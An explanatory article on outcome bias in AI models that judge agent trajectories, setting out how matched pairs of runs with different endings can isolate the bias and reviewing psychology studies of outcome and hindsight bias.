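# Matched-trajectory tests of outcome bias in AI judges

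## What is outcome bias in a judge of AI agents?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out when the result adds nothing to what the rater already knows about the decision's quality. The idea comes from psychology, where Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate other people's decisions after reading how those decisions had turned out. The bias matters in AI because developers now use AI models as judges to score records of what other AI systems did. If a record shows the outcome, the judge may rate the same action higher after a success than after a failure.

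### One refund, two endings

An *agent* is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions, such as calling a software tool, and reading each result before acting again. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk where the agent has seven tools and a written procedure. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check whether the order is eligible for a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case on if the order is ineligible, and write a reply that claims only what the tools have shown.

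Suppose a customer asks that desk for the money back on a pair of $60 headphones. The agent follows the procedure in order, the eligibility check returns an authorised refund of $60, and the agent issues it and tells the customer that the refund is on its way. Overnight the bank completes the transfer. Now suppose instead that the bank rejects the transfer, because the customer closed the card that afternoon, and that no tool at the desk shows whether a card is still open. (The bank is an invention for this example. Mohammadi's desk is deterministic.)

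A *trajectory* is the full record of one such run: the task, each action, what the environment returned, and the ending. The *outcome* is how the run ended, which here means whether the money arrived. A *step* is one action together with the information the agent had when it acted. The refund step contains the call that sent $60 and everything the agent had read by then, but not the bank's response. Mohammadi counts a tool's response as part of the step, which is convenient for finding faults, but a test for outcome bias has to exclude the response because it may reveal the outcome.

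A *judge* is an AI model used to score a trajectory or its steps. A step score should usually measure *step quality*, which is how good the action was given what the agent could know at the time. By that standard, the refund step is equally good whether the card is closed or open.

### Why anyone scores single steps

Scoring only the ending would be simpler, but agents now work for a long time before they reach one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a typical agent run at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The whole run may receive a single reward at the end. Working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame is the *credit assignment* problem.

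A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does not try to solve it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in attempt *i* receives the same training signal:

signal = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the final reward of attempt *i* and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group of attempts. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then costs no more than each of the dozens of correct actions after it. At the refund desk, a closed card would teach the agent to do less of everything it did, including verifying the customer and checking eligibility. More attempts would average out some of this bad luck, but attempts cost money, and the noise has several sources. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, list the agent's own later actions, the environment's responses and the length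 of the run, all of which affect the final return without belonging to the step under examination.

Judges offer a way to avoid this problem. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions by searching, and had a judge label each search Good or Bad, given the completed run and the correct answer. On 20 trajectories, they compared human labels with several ways of scoring individual turns. Copying the final reward onto every turn agreed with the humans least, while the best judge reached roughly 80% agreement. The sample is small, but the direction is what one would expect, because failed and successful runs both contain a mix of useful and pointless searches.

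Better step scores can also improve the agents trained on them. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model completed 72.8% of the test tasks when trained with final rewards alone, and 82.9% when trained with a judge that read each finished run and scored whether each action had helped.

In training, a biased step score would bring back part of the noise that the judge was meant to remove. In evaluation, it would lead a developer to look for a fault in a step that had none. Some agents also keep written lessons from earlier runs, and these can mislead them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) found that when models were given a lesson written after a chance failure of the better tool, they named the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% when they were given an irrelevant note instead.

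### Process scores and outcome scores

An *outcome score* records whether the run reached its goal, and a *process score* records how well the agent worked, either over the whole run or at one action (a step score). In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give every run both an outcome score and a process score, for reasons that apply to judges in general.

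Their agents operate websites on a user's behalf, and websites get in the way. An agent may find the right product and then hit a login wall, without having been given a password. A single score has to either credit a run that left the user with nothing or punish an agent that did what it could. The outcome score is therefore a plain yes or no: would a reasonable user consider the task done? The process score comes from a list of criteria, each worth some number of points:

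process score = points earned / points available, over the criteria that apply

Rosset and colleagues don't deduct process points for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as login walls, sold-out items and closed businesses, provided the agent reports them clearly. An agent does lose points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt. Each criterion covers only whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that step. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood and then searches competently for hotels there loses points for the neighbourhood but not for the search.

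The process and outcome scores often differ. Across three sets of web tasks and two agents, Rosset and colleagues' verifier passed more runs on process than on outcome, by 8 to 24 percentage points. For GPT-5 on WebTailBench, one of the sets, it passed 63.5% of runs on process and 39.9% on outcome.

The refund with the closed card gets a full process score but a failed outcome. In the opposite case, the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, and the order happens to be eligible for a full refund. The agent refunds the right amount and, as Mohammadi notes, the customer gets the same reply as after a correct refund. This is a lucky success, and only a process score can capture the skipped check.

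A separate process score can still depend on the outcome, however. The model that awards the process points works from screenshots of the whole run, including the login wall. Rosset and colleagues validated it against human annotators, who had also seen the whole run and might share any bias the model has. One of their rules also makes the process score depend on the result by design. When a task leaves out a detail and the agent guesses instead of asking, it loses process points if the guess leads to errors. Two agents could make the same guess on the same evidence and receive different process scores because only one guess turned out to be right.

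### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with *hindsight bias*, which is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once it is known. Outcome bias affects a rating of quality rather than an estimate of probability, and a judge can have either bias without the other.

Suppose the bank had a 2% chance of rejecting the transfer, given everything the agent could see, and a fair score for the refund step is 9 out of 10. Someone asks three judges how likely a rejection looked beforehand and how good the step was. The numbers are invented.

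| Judge | Chance of rejection: after success / after failure | Step score: after success / after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias only | 2% / 2% | 9 / 6 |
| Hindsight bias only | 2% / 30% | 9 / 9 |
| Both | 2% / 30% | 9 / 6 |

The judge with only outcome bias rates the rejection as unforeseeable but still takes off three points. The judge with only hindsight bias overestimates the odds of rejection, but this doesn't lower its score because it scores the step on whether the agent followed the written procedure, which does not mention closed cards. When a judge has both biases, the inflated probability may explain the lower score, since sending money without a further check would be careless if the risk of rejection were 30%. It may also explain none of the reduction. Correcting a judge's estimate of the odds will therefore help only to the extent that the estimate affected the score.

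A judge is sometimes right to change a score after a failure. Suppose the agent had refunded $80 where the policy authorised $60, the judge had overlooked the discrepancy, and the run ended with the finance team reversing the payment. The reversal is evidence about the step, so it should lower the score. Such an outcome is *diagnostic*. The closed card is not diagnostic, because it reveals nothing about the agent's choice that was not already in the record.

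Whether a lower score shows outcome bias also depends on what the developer wanted the score to measure. The scoring prompt in *DENSE* (2026) has the judge read the complete run and mark down actions that looked reasonable locally but that later events undid or made redundant. This score measures an action's contribution, which depends on what happened next. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge receives only what the agent had at that step and the agent's output, so its score is much closer to a measure of the step's quality. A judge that follows the *DENSE* prompt and lowers its score for the refund with the closed card is arguably doing what it was asked to do. If a developer then reads the score as step quality, the same drop is outcome bias, or at least has the same effect.

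Liu and colleagues had judges score whether actions from successful runs had helped, first from the *prefix* (the part of the trajectory up to that action) and then from the whole run. The average score from one judge, a commercial model called JEV, rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and scores from the other five judges also rose. The researchers had masked the outcome labels, but they acknowledge that a full trajectory can suggest how the task ended. The rise may mean, as they believe, that later events revealed a contribution that was not visible earlier. It may also include a bonus for being part of a success, and the two effects are hard to tell apart in practice.

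They did check that judges do not give every action in a run the same high score. When asked whether each action had helped, JEV gave an average score of 0.659 to actions that completed a subgoal and 0.298 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the task would succeed, it gave the two groups similar scores, 0.632 and 0.577, because the answer is the same at every step when the judge can see the whole run. This is good evidence that the judge can tell useful actions from useless ones. It cannot rule out the bonus, because adding the same amount to the score of every action in a successful run would not change the differences between those scores.

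### Why average scores cannot reveal the bias

Across many real runs, the average step scores of successful and failed runs will nearly always differ. This difference is very weak evidence of outcome bias, because better steps also lead to success more often.

A judge with no outcome bias can still give higher average scores to steps from successful runs than to steps from failed ones. Suppose it gives 9 to a sound refund step and 3 to a careless one, whether or not the run succeeds. If 90 of 100 sound refunds succeed and 50 of 100 careless ones do, the successful runs contain 90 sound steps and 50 careless ones, with an average score of 6.9. The failed runs contain 10 sound steps and 50 careless ones, with an average of 4.0, so the gap is 2.9 points.

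If a judge does add a bonus *b* to every step in a successful run, the gap becomes

gap = *b* + (average quality of steps in successful runs − average quality of steps in failed runs)

and the averages alone cannot separate the two terms. With a bonus of one point, the gap in the example is 3.9. But at another desk, where sound refunds succeed 95% of the time and careless ones 20%, the fair judge shows a gap of 4.6, which is larger than the biased judge's. The confusion can run the other way too. If an agent takes the most care over the hardest cases, and those cases fail most often, the quality term turns negative and may hide a real bias.

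Comparing only steps of equal quality would require a measure of quality that the outcome has not influenced, and people agree less about quality than about success. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, pairs of annotators labelled the same web runs. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) was 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process.

Mohammadi found a related problem in a judge that had to flag faulty runs after reading only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply identical. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct runs from which Mohammadi had made them equally often, so it had detected none of these faults. Its flags followed the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, and none of the 50 correct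 runs in which the agent passed on an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order.

A matched-trajectory test isolates outcome bias by keeping the steps fixed and changing the ending. Mohammadi did the reverse for those four faults, changing a step and keeping the reply fixed. A *matched pair* is, roughly, two trajectories with the same actions and the same information up to the judged step, but different outcomes, such as the refund with the open card and the refund with the closed card. The judge scores the refund step in each, and its *outcome sensitivity* for that step is the score after the good outcome minus the score after the bad one. Because the step is the same in both trajectories, the quality term in the equation above is zero, regardless of how often sound refunds succeed at that desk. A judge that gives 9 and 9 has an outcome sensitivity of zero, while one that gives 9 and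 6 has an outcome sensitivity of three points, caused by whether the card was open, which the agent could not check.

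## What must two trajectories share for the outcome to be the only difference?

The refund test blames the closed card for the lower score because nothing else in the two records could have caused it. To make that requirement exact, write the judge's score as

*J*(*h*, *a*, *o*)

where *h* is the information the agent had before the step, *a* is the action and *o* is the outcome. For the refund step, *a* is the call that sent $60 and *o* is a completed or a rejected transfer. The judge's outcome sensitivity for that step is

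*S* = *J*(*h*, *a*, good) − *J*(*h*, *a*, bad)

A language model can give the same record different scores on different readings, so *J* here means its average score over many readings.

Baron and Hershey did the same subtraction with people's ratings and called the result outcome bias. They could call it a bias because they had designed their cases so that the outcome should not affect the ratings. In other cases, a judge may have a good reason to change its score when the outcome changes, so it is safer to measure how much the score changes first and then ask how much of that change is a mistake.

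Measuring the difference between ratings of two versions of a case is easier with language models than with people. In one experiment, each participant rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which made the difference smaller. Giving the versions to different people avoids this, but then the raters differ as well as the outcomes. A language model can score each version in a fresh session, with no memory of the other.

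### What has to match

Apart from the outcome, the two records should have the following in common.

| What must match | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Task | The same refund may be right under one policy and wrong under another |
| Prefix | A warning in only one record would give that agent a reason to stop |
| Stated reasoning | A careful explanation may raise the score of an identical call |
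| Action | An $80 refund is worse than a $60 refund if the policy authorised $60 |
| Length | Judges tend to favour longer text |
| Format | A judge may react to a heading or a block of error text |

The stated reasoning is whatever the agent wrote before acting. It counts as part of *a* here because the agent produces it as part of the step.

Length and format affect judges even though they have no bearing on step quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers and measured the effect on eight AI judges. Length bias was 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges also favoured an authoritative tone and a fluent style. In a matched pair, differences in length and style arise mostly in the ending. A successful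 tool call may return one line and a failed one forty lines of error messages, so a tester should give both the same length and layout.

Even two one-line endings differ in wording as well as outcome, and a judge may react to the word *rejected* or *completed* itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about any experiment that edits one fact in a prompt. The edit also changes the wording, so the measured effect combines the two. A tester can estimate the effect of wording by rewriting an ending without changing its meaning, for example from "the bank completed the transfer" to "the transfer went through". If that alone moves the score by half a point, a half-point difference between the two outcomes is little evidence of outcome bias.

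### Why early steps are hard to match

The refund pair is unusually convenient because the bank acts overnight, after the agent's last message, so the two trajectories contain exactly the same actions. If the bank answered at once, the agent would read the rejection and might ask for another card or offer store credit. If the judge then had to score an early step, such as verifying the customer, the two records would still match up to that step, but they would differ after the bank's answer, and the judge would see those differences.

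Let *l* stand for the later steps, with *l*₁ in the successful run and *l*₂ in the failed one. The difference between the two scores is then

*J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₁, good) − *J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₂, bad) = [*J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₁, good) − *J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₁, bad)] + [*J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₁, bad) − *J*(*h*, *a*, *l*₂, bad)]

Comparing a judge's scores on two ordinary runs gives only the sum of two effects. The first is the judge's sensitivity to the outcome when the later steps are held fixed. The second is the effect of the later steps themselves, since a clumsy apology near the end may lower the score of a good identity check near the beginning.

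Running an agent repeatedly until it has both succeeded and failed does not produce a matched pair, because the runs diverge almost immediately. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token (a word or part of a word). Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, only moved that point to the 56th token.

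In one of their examples, an agent was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task, adding a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. The agent then planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The outcomes were opposite, but a judge scoring the first tool call in each run would also be scoring different actions.

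Whole trajectories match only if the outcomes diverge after the last action or if the tester scripts the later actions. A script has to make sense under both outcomes. For example, if an agent has asked a bank to issue a refund, it can naturally tell the customer that the refund is on its way before the bank answers. The same message would make no sense just after a rejection, and a judge that marks it down may mark down the earlier steps too. It helps to hide the bank's answer from the agent until the script ends.

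A tester could also delete the later steps and show the judge only the prefix, the action and one line about the outcome. The two records would then differ only in that line, but they would be shorter than what the judge normally reads. Outcome bias may be larger in these short records because the outcome makes up more of the text.

### When a score ought to move

Suppose an agent can do a job with either of two tools that cost the same. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the agent knows this. The judge also knows the success rates, but its copy of the record leaves out which tool the agent called, and it considers the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

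P(better tool | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

P(better tool | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

Suppose choosing the better tool deserves 9 points and choosing the worse one deserves 3. The judge's best estimate is 0.60 × 9 + 0.40 × 3 = 6.6 after a success and 0.20 × 9 + 0.80 × 3 = 4.2 after a failure. Its outcome sensitivity is 2.4 points, although it has made no mistake. The outcome is diagnostic because it is evidence about a choice the judge could not see.

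Without the outcome, the judge's estimate would be 6.0. Three quarters of runs succeed, so the average of its estimates after success (6.6) and failure (4.2) is 0.75 × 6.6 + 0.25 × 4.2, which is also 6.0. A judge that reasons correctly will raise some scores and lower others when it learns how runs ended, but its average score won't change.

If the record again includes the tool's name, the judge can see whether the agent made the 9-point choice or the 3-point choice, and a failure cannot change which choice it made. The correct sensitivity to the outcome is therefore zero for either tool, and any remaining difference is an error.

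The correct sensitivity in this example has a simple general form:

(quality of choosing the better tool − quality of choosing the worse one) × [P(better tool | success) − P(better tool | failure)]

With the tool hidden, this is 6 × 0.40 = 2.4. Naming the tool makes the bracket zero, because the judge is then certain of the choice after either outcome. The quality difference is also zero if the agent had no way of learning the success rates, because choosing the 60% tool was then no worse a decision than choosing the 90% tool. In that case, the score should be the same after either outcome, even when the judge can't tell which tool the agent used.

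That last case depends on defining quality relative to what the agent knew. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) defends this way of evaluating decisions. He argues that outcomes measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An agent using an unfamiliar tool for the first time lacks that information.

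Baron and Hershey sorted information into three kinds. *Actor Information* is known only to the decision maker, *Judge Information* only to the judge, and *Joint Information* to both. In the hidden-tool version of the example, the name of the tool is Actor Information. They argued that to demonstrate a bias, an experimenter should leave no Actor Information, so that the judge has everything the actor had, plus the outcome. This is easier with agents than with people, because a developer can log every tool call. But some Actor Information remains if the developer has shortened the tool outputs or removed the agent's reasoning.

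An outcome can also provide information about the world without providing any about the decision. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black learns a little about the mix, while someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts the card back learns nothing. The draw from the unknown deck is a reason to choose differently next time, but not to criticise a choice made before it.

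### Facts the judge fills in

A judge can form different beliefs about a fact that both records leave out. If it reads that a transfer was rejected, it may infer that something about the customer looked suspicious and that the agent should have noticed. Neither record contains such a sign, but the judge now assumes a different *h* for each.

Political scientists have the same difficulty with surveys that change one fact in a story. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of calling a country "a democracy", which also changes where people think it is. Their condition for a clean comparison is

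*B*(version 1) = *B*(version 2)

where *B* is what a respondent believes about the background features of the story. They predicted that people would fill in missing facts from real-world correlations, and their own surveys supported this. Real refunds probably do fail more often when something was visibly wrong beforehand, so a judge that fills in facts in the same way will suspect the agent after a rejection.

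Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking respondents to consider the story in the abstract did not work. Specifying background details worked for those details and for others closely correlated with them. Writing the story so that chance determined the fact in question tended to reduce the differences in all background beliefs, although this method has its own problems. In the refund example, a tester could specify that no tool at the desk shows whether a card is open, or that transfers fail because of a random fault at the bank.

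There is some evidence that language models fill in facts too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that a model given an ambiguous prompt tends to reproduce correlations from its training data, and that adding facts to the prompt can have side effects. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) changed one attribute of a simulated user and found that choices related to other attributes could shift as well. Specifying a definite preference on another attribute reduced the shift more than specifying that the user had no preference. Both papers studied models that were simulating people, not judging agents. If judges behave similarly, their beliefs may shift less when they are told "the card was open at the last check" than when they are told "the agent knew nothing about the card".

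The log's wording about chance may also matter. *Lessons from Luck* measured how much a lesson written after a chance failure affected the next choice of tool. The effect was 4.2 percentage points where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points where it did not. These were different tasks, and the study measured tool choice rather than a judge's score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

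A tester can check for this problem with what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test, a question whose answer should be the same for both versions. After each ending, the tester asks the judge how likely it is that the agent had seen a sign of trouble with the card. If the judge's estimate is higher after the rejection, the judge is treating the two versions as different in more than their outcome. The higher estimate may be a reasonable guess or hindsight bias, but either way the tester can't attribute the drop in the judge's score only to a direct effect of the outcome.

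### When the correct difference is zero

These cases follow from one condition. Let *q* be the quality of the step and *I* everything the judge sees apart from the outcome. If the tester asks for step quality, the best score the judge can give is its expected value of *q*, so the correct sensitivity is

*S*\* = E[*q* | *I*, good] − E[*q* | *I*, bad]

This is zero if *q* and *o* are independent given *I*, which means that learning the outcome would not change the probability of any level of quality:

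P(*q* | *I*, *o*) = P(*q* | *I*)

The condition holds if *I* determines the quality of the step. Quality depends only on *h* and *a*, so a judge that has both and fully understands them can learn nothing more about quality from the outcome. The condition also holds if the cause of the outcome is unrelated to quality, such as a random bank fault that is equally likely after a sound refund and a careless one.

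Real judges do not understand everything they read, so giving them complete information is only a partial safeguard. The judge that overlooked the $80 refund had all the information the agent had, but it would still be right to lower its score after the finance team reversed the payment, because the reversal was a clue that it had missed something. A bank fault gives no such clue, even to a careless judge, if the record makes clear that the fault was random. Matched tests are therefore easier to interpret when an outside event causes the failure than when the agent's own work does.

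Baron and Hershey faced a similar problem in their medical cases. Some participants in a pilot study thought that a patient's death reflected on the physician's skill at surgery. In a later experiment, the researchers specified that hospital staff operated and that the physician who made the decision had no control over which of them did. They also gave participants the probability of death, so that a death would not change their estimate of the risk. An agent's step often combines a choice with its execution too. The decision to edit a file may be sound even if the edit is faulty, and a failed test afterward is evidence about how well the edit was made.

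Researchers have disagreed about whether a study of judging by outcomes must establish that it is a bias for the results to be useful. Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised research on the subject for failing to do so. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring a cause from an effect that could have had another cause. He also argued that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias.

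The charge of fallacy is mistaken if it applies to inferences like the one about the hidden tool. A failure lowers the probability that the agent chose the better tool from 0.50 to 0.20, even though it does not prove that the agent chose the worse one. Lipshitz's other point is more useful here. A developer may want to know that a judge's scores move by two points with the outcome, whether or not the movement is rational. But to call the two points a bias, the developer has to show that *S*\* is zero, or at least smaller than two.

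### "Was this sound?" and "did this help?"

The derivation assumed the tester was asking about the decision as it stood when the agent made it. A different question can have a different correct answer, even when the judge has complete information and the outcome is pure chance.

| Question about the refund | Should the closed card change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Was it sound, given what the agent knew? | No |
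| Did it help the customer? | Yes, because the money never arrived |
| Should this agent handle the next refund? | Only if the rejection is evidence about the agent |
| How responsible is the agent for the missing money? | It depends on what "responsible" means |

Baron and Hershey asked about the "quality of thinking" that went into a decision and avoided the word "responsible". An earlier study had found that people considered a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. But people may take a question about responsibility to be about blame or punishment, and there are reasonable arguments for punishing worse consequences more severely. For example, it is often hard to find out what someone knew, and the damage is a clue to how negligent they were. Baron and Hershey recognised that even "bad decision" can be ambiguous, since people sometimes use it to mean a decision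 that turned out badly.

Scoring prompts for AI judges can cause the same confusion. "Was this a good step?" can refer to the step's soundness or its contribution, the two readings that separate *Counsel* from *DENSE*. The prompt for a matched test should therefore instruct the judge to assess whether the action was sound given only what the agent knew at that step. This instruction may not remove the outcome's effect on the score. In *Lessons from Luck*, a similar note in the instructions for writing lessons reduced choices of the worse tool after a chance failure by only about a third.

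Asking both questions about the same pair also helps check whether the test works. A judge that has read and understood the ending should change its answer to "did this help?" but not to "was this sound?". If neither answer changes, the judge may have ignored the ending, in which case the unchanged soundness answer isn't evidence that it resists outcome bias. If both change by the same amount, the judge probably isn't distinguishing between the questions.

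### Why the test needs bad decisions too

A judge can most easily avoid outcome bias by giving every step the same score. If *J*(*h*, *a*, *o*) is always 7, then *S* = 7 − 7 = 0 for every pair. This judge would pass any test that measured only outcome sensitivity, but its scores would be useless because it gives a careless refund as many points as a sound one.

A two-by-two design detects it by crossing good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes. At the refund desk, the good decision is to send $60 after the eligibility check has authorised it, and the bad decision is to send $60 without running the check, on an order that happens to be eligible. In each case the bank either completes the transfer or rejects it because of a random fault, which gives four trajectories. The two versions of each decision match in everything except the outcome. The good and bad decisions differ only in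 the skipped check, so comparing them when the outcome is the same measures whether the judge can recognise decision quality.

The following scores are invented. The *quality difference* is the average score of the good decision minus the average score of the bad one, and the last column is the average of the two outcome sensitivities.

| Judge | Good decision: success / failure | Bad decision: success / failure | Quality difference | Average sensitivity |
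|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 / 9 | 3 / 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Constant | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores only the outcome | 9 / 3 | 9 / 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Adds two points for success | 9 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Forgives faults after success | 9 / 9 | 9 / 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sound judge and the constant judge have the same sensitivity, and only the quality difference separates them. The bad decision also needs both outcomes, because the judge in the last row has a sensitivity of zero for the good decision but six points for the bad one. A test that used only sound steps would miss its bias. Such judges may well exist. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests AI judges for a catalogue of biases that includes "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores errors in the reasoning because the final result is correct. Averaging the two sensitivities would hide that the last judge is biased only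 on the bad decision, so a tester should report them separately.

Dividing the sensitivity by the quality difference also lets us compare judges that use different ranges of the scale. One judge might score nearly everything between 6 and 7, with a quality difference of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.3, while another uses the whole scale, with a quality difference of 6 and a sensitivity of 1. The first judge has the smaller sensitivity, but changing the outcome moves its score 60% as much as changing a bad decision to a good one, compared with 17% for the second. If a training method rescales the scores by their spread, as GRPO does with final rewards, the first judge could distort training more.

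More accurate judges may also be less biased. Across the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, those that more often picked the better of two answers were much less likely to change their verdict when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.957). But this result comes from one benchmark and concerns bias towards an answer's position. A more accurate judge could still have a strong outcome bias, particularly if knowing the outcome usually helps it find faults.

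*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* separates bias from plain error in another way, by measuring bias only on cases that the judge originally got right. For steps, this would mean finding those that a judge scores correctly without the outcome, then checking whether adding the outcome changes the scores. The constant judge would score either the good steps or the bad ones wrongly, so the filter would exclude that group. An erratic judge is harder to deal with because it gets some steps right by luck. It will get many of those wrong on a second reading whatever the outcome is, so the filter can make random error look like bias. Having the judge score the unchanged record a second time shows how often correct scores change by chance.

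## What have paired written cases shown about people and language models?

Psychologists were comparing matched pairs long before AI agents existed. Each pair consists of two short written cases, usually a paragraph about one decision, that differ only in their ending. Researchers have since given similar cases to language models. Written cases are much simpler than an agent's run, but they show how much an ending can change a rating when nearly everything else is fixed.

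### Surgery and gambling

One of Baron and Hershey's cases concerns a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students rated this and 14 other decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The cases included seven matched pairs.

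| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a worthless test for a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing between two tests, result points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
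| Choosing between two tests, result points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The ratings differed by 0.70 points on average, or about half their typical standard deviation. The students knew the odds, so this difference measures outcome bias rather than hindsight bias.

The 0.70 may be an underestimate, because these are the students who remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. Twenty students is also a small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and a preregistered plan, and dropped the design in which everyone rated both versions. It also found higher ratings after good outcomes.

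Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students afterwards whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but those four had still rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. If AI judges are similar, asking one whether the outcome influenced its score will not reveal much.

Participants could suspect that the physician knew something the case left out, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles, where a fair roulette wheel settled the result and there was nothing else to know. In one pair of cases, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average difference across four such pairs was 9.9 points. Ratings also depended on the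 outcome of the option he had *not* chosen. Participants rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

The suspicion about hidden facts may still explain some of the effect in the medical cases. In the later experiment where hospital staff operated, success still led to higher ratings, but in the four pairs shared with an earlier experiment, the average difference fell from about 6 points to about 3 on the 60-point scale. The added detail may not fully explain the drop, because the participants were different and some of the questions had changed.

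Baron and Hershey suggested that outcomes affect how people judge decisions because an outcome draws attention to the arguments it fits. After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death would seem a stronger reason not to operate. They tested this by having participants rate the importance of reasons for and against each decision. Participants rated the reasons for surgery as more important after a success when a physician had chosen it, but not when the patient had. The outcome still changed how they rated the patients' decisions, so attention to the matching arguments explains at most part of the effect.

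### Estimating the odds afterwards

In the classic experiment on hindsight bias, as Baron and Hershey describe it, Fischhoff (1975) told people a scenario and its ending, then asked what probability other people would give that ending if they did not know it had happened. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities actually given by people who had not been told the ending. Which details of the scenario participants considered relevant also depended on the ending they had read.

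Fischhoff measured only probability estimates. Baron and Hershey thought inflated estimates would probably also distort ratings of decisions, but their own cases stated the odds. An experiment that omits the odds and collects both estimates and ratings can show how hindsight bias and outcome bias combine.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń used a pair of cases about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood precautions before, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in the neutral ending, while in the bad ending a sudden downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

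Participants each read one ending and answered six questions: how likely a flood had been, whether Ms. Russel had good reason to expect none, whether she was reckless, whether she was negligent, how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved. Among 169 people, the bad ending led to harsher answers about probability, culpability and blame. The study therefore measures hindsight bias directly, as well as the outcome's effect on judgements of responsibility. The negligence question comes closest to measuring step quality, because it asks whether she *should* have been aware of a substantial risk.

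Kneer and Skoczeń then analysed how much of the effect on blame the other answers could explain. Once they accounted for negligence and for Ms. Russel's reasons to expect no flood, the remaining effect on blame was not statistically significant. For punishment, the other answers accounted for only about a third of the effect. The analysis is statistical and uses answers that the same people gave minutes apart, so it cannot prove that inflated estimates of the odds caused the blame. It does suggest that hindsight matters a great deal when people must estimate the odds themselves, though the roulette wheel case shows that outcome bias can persist when the odds are known.

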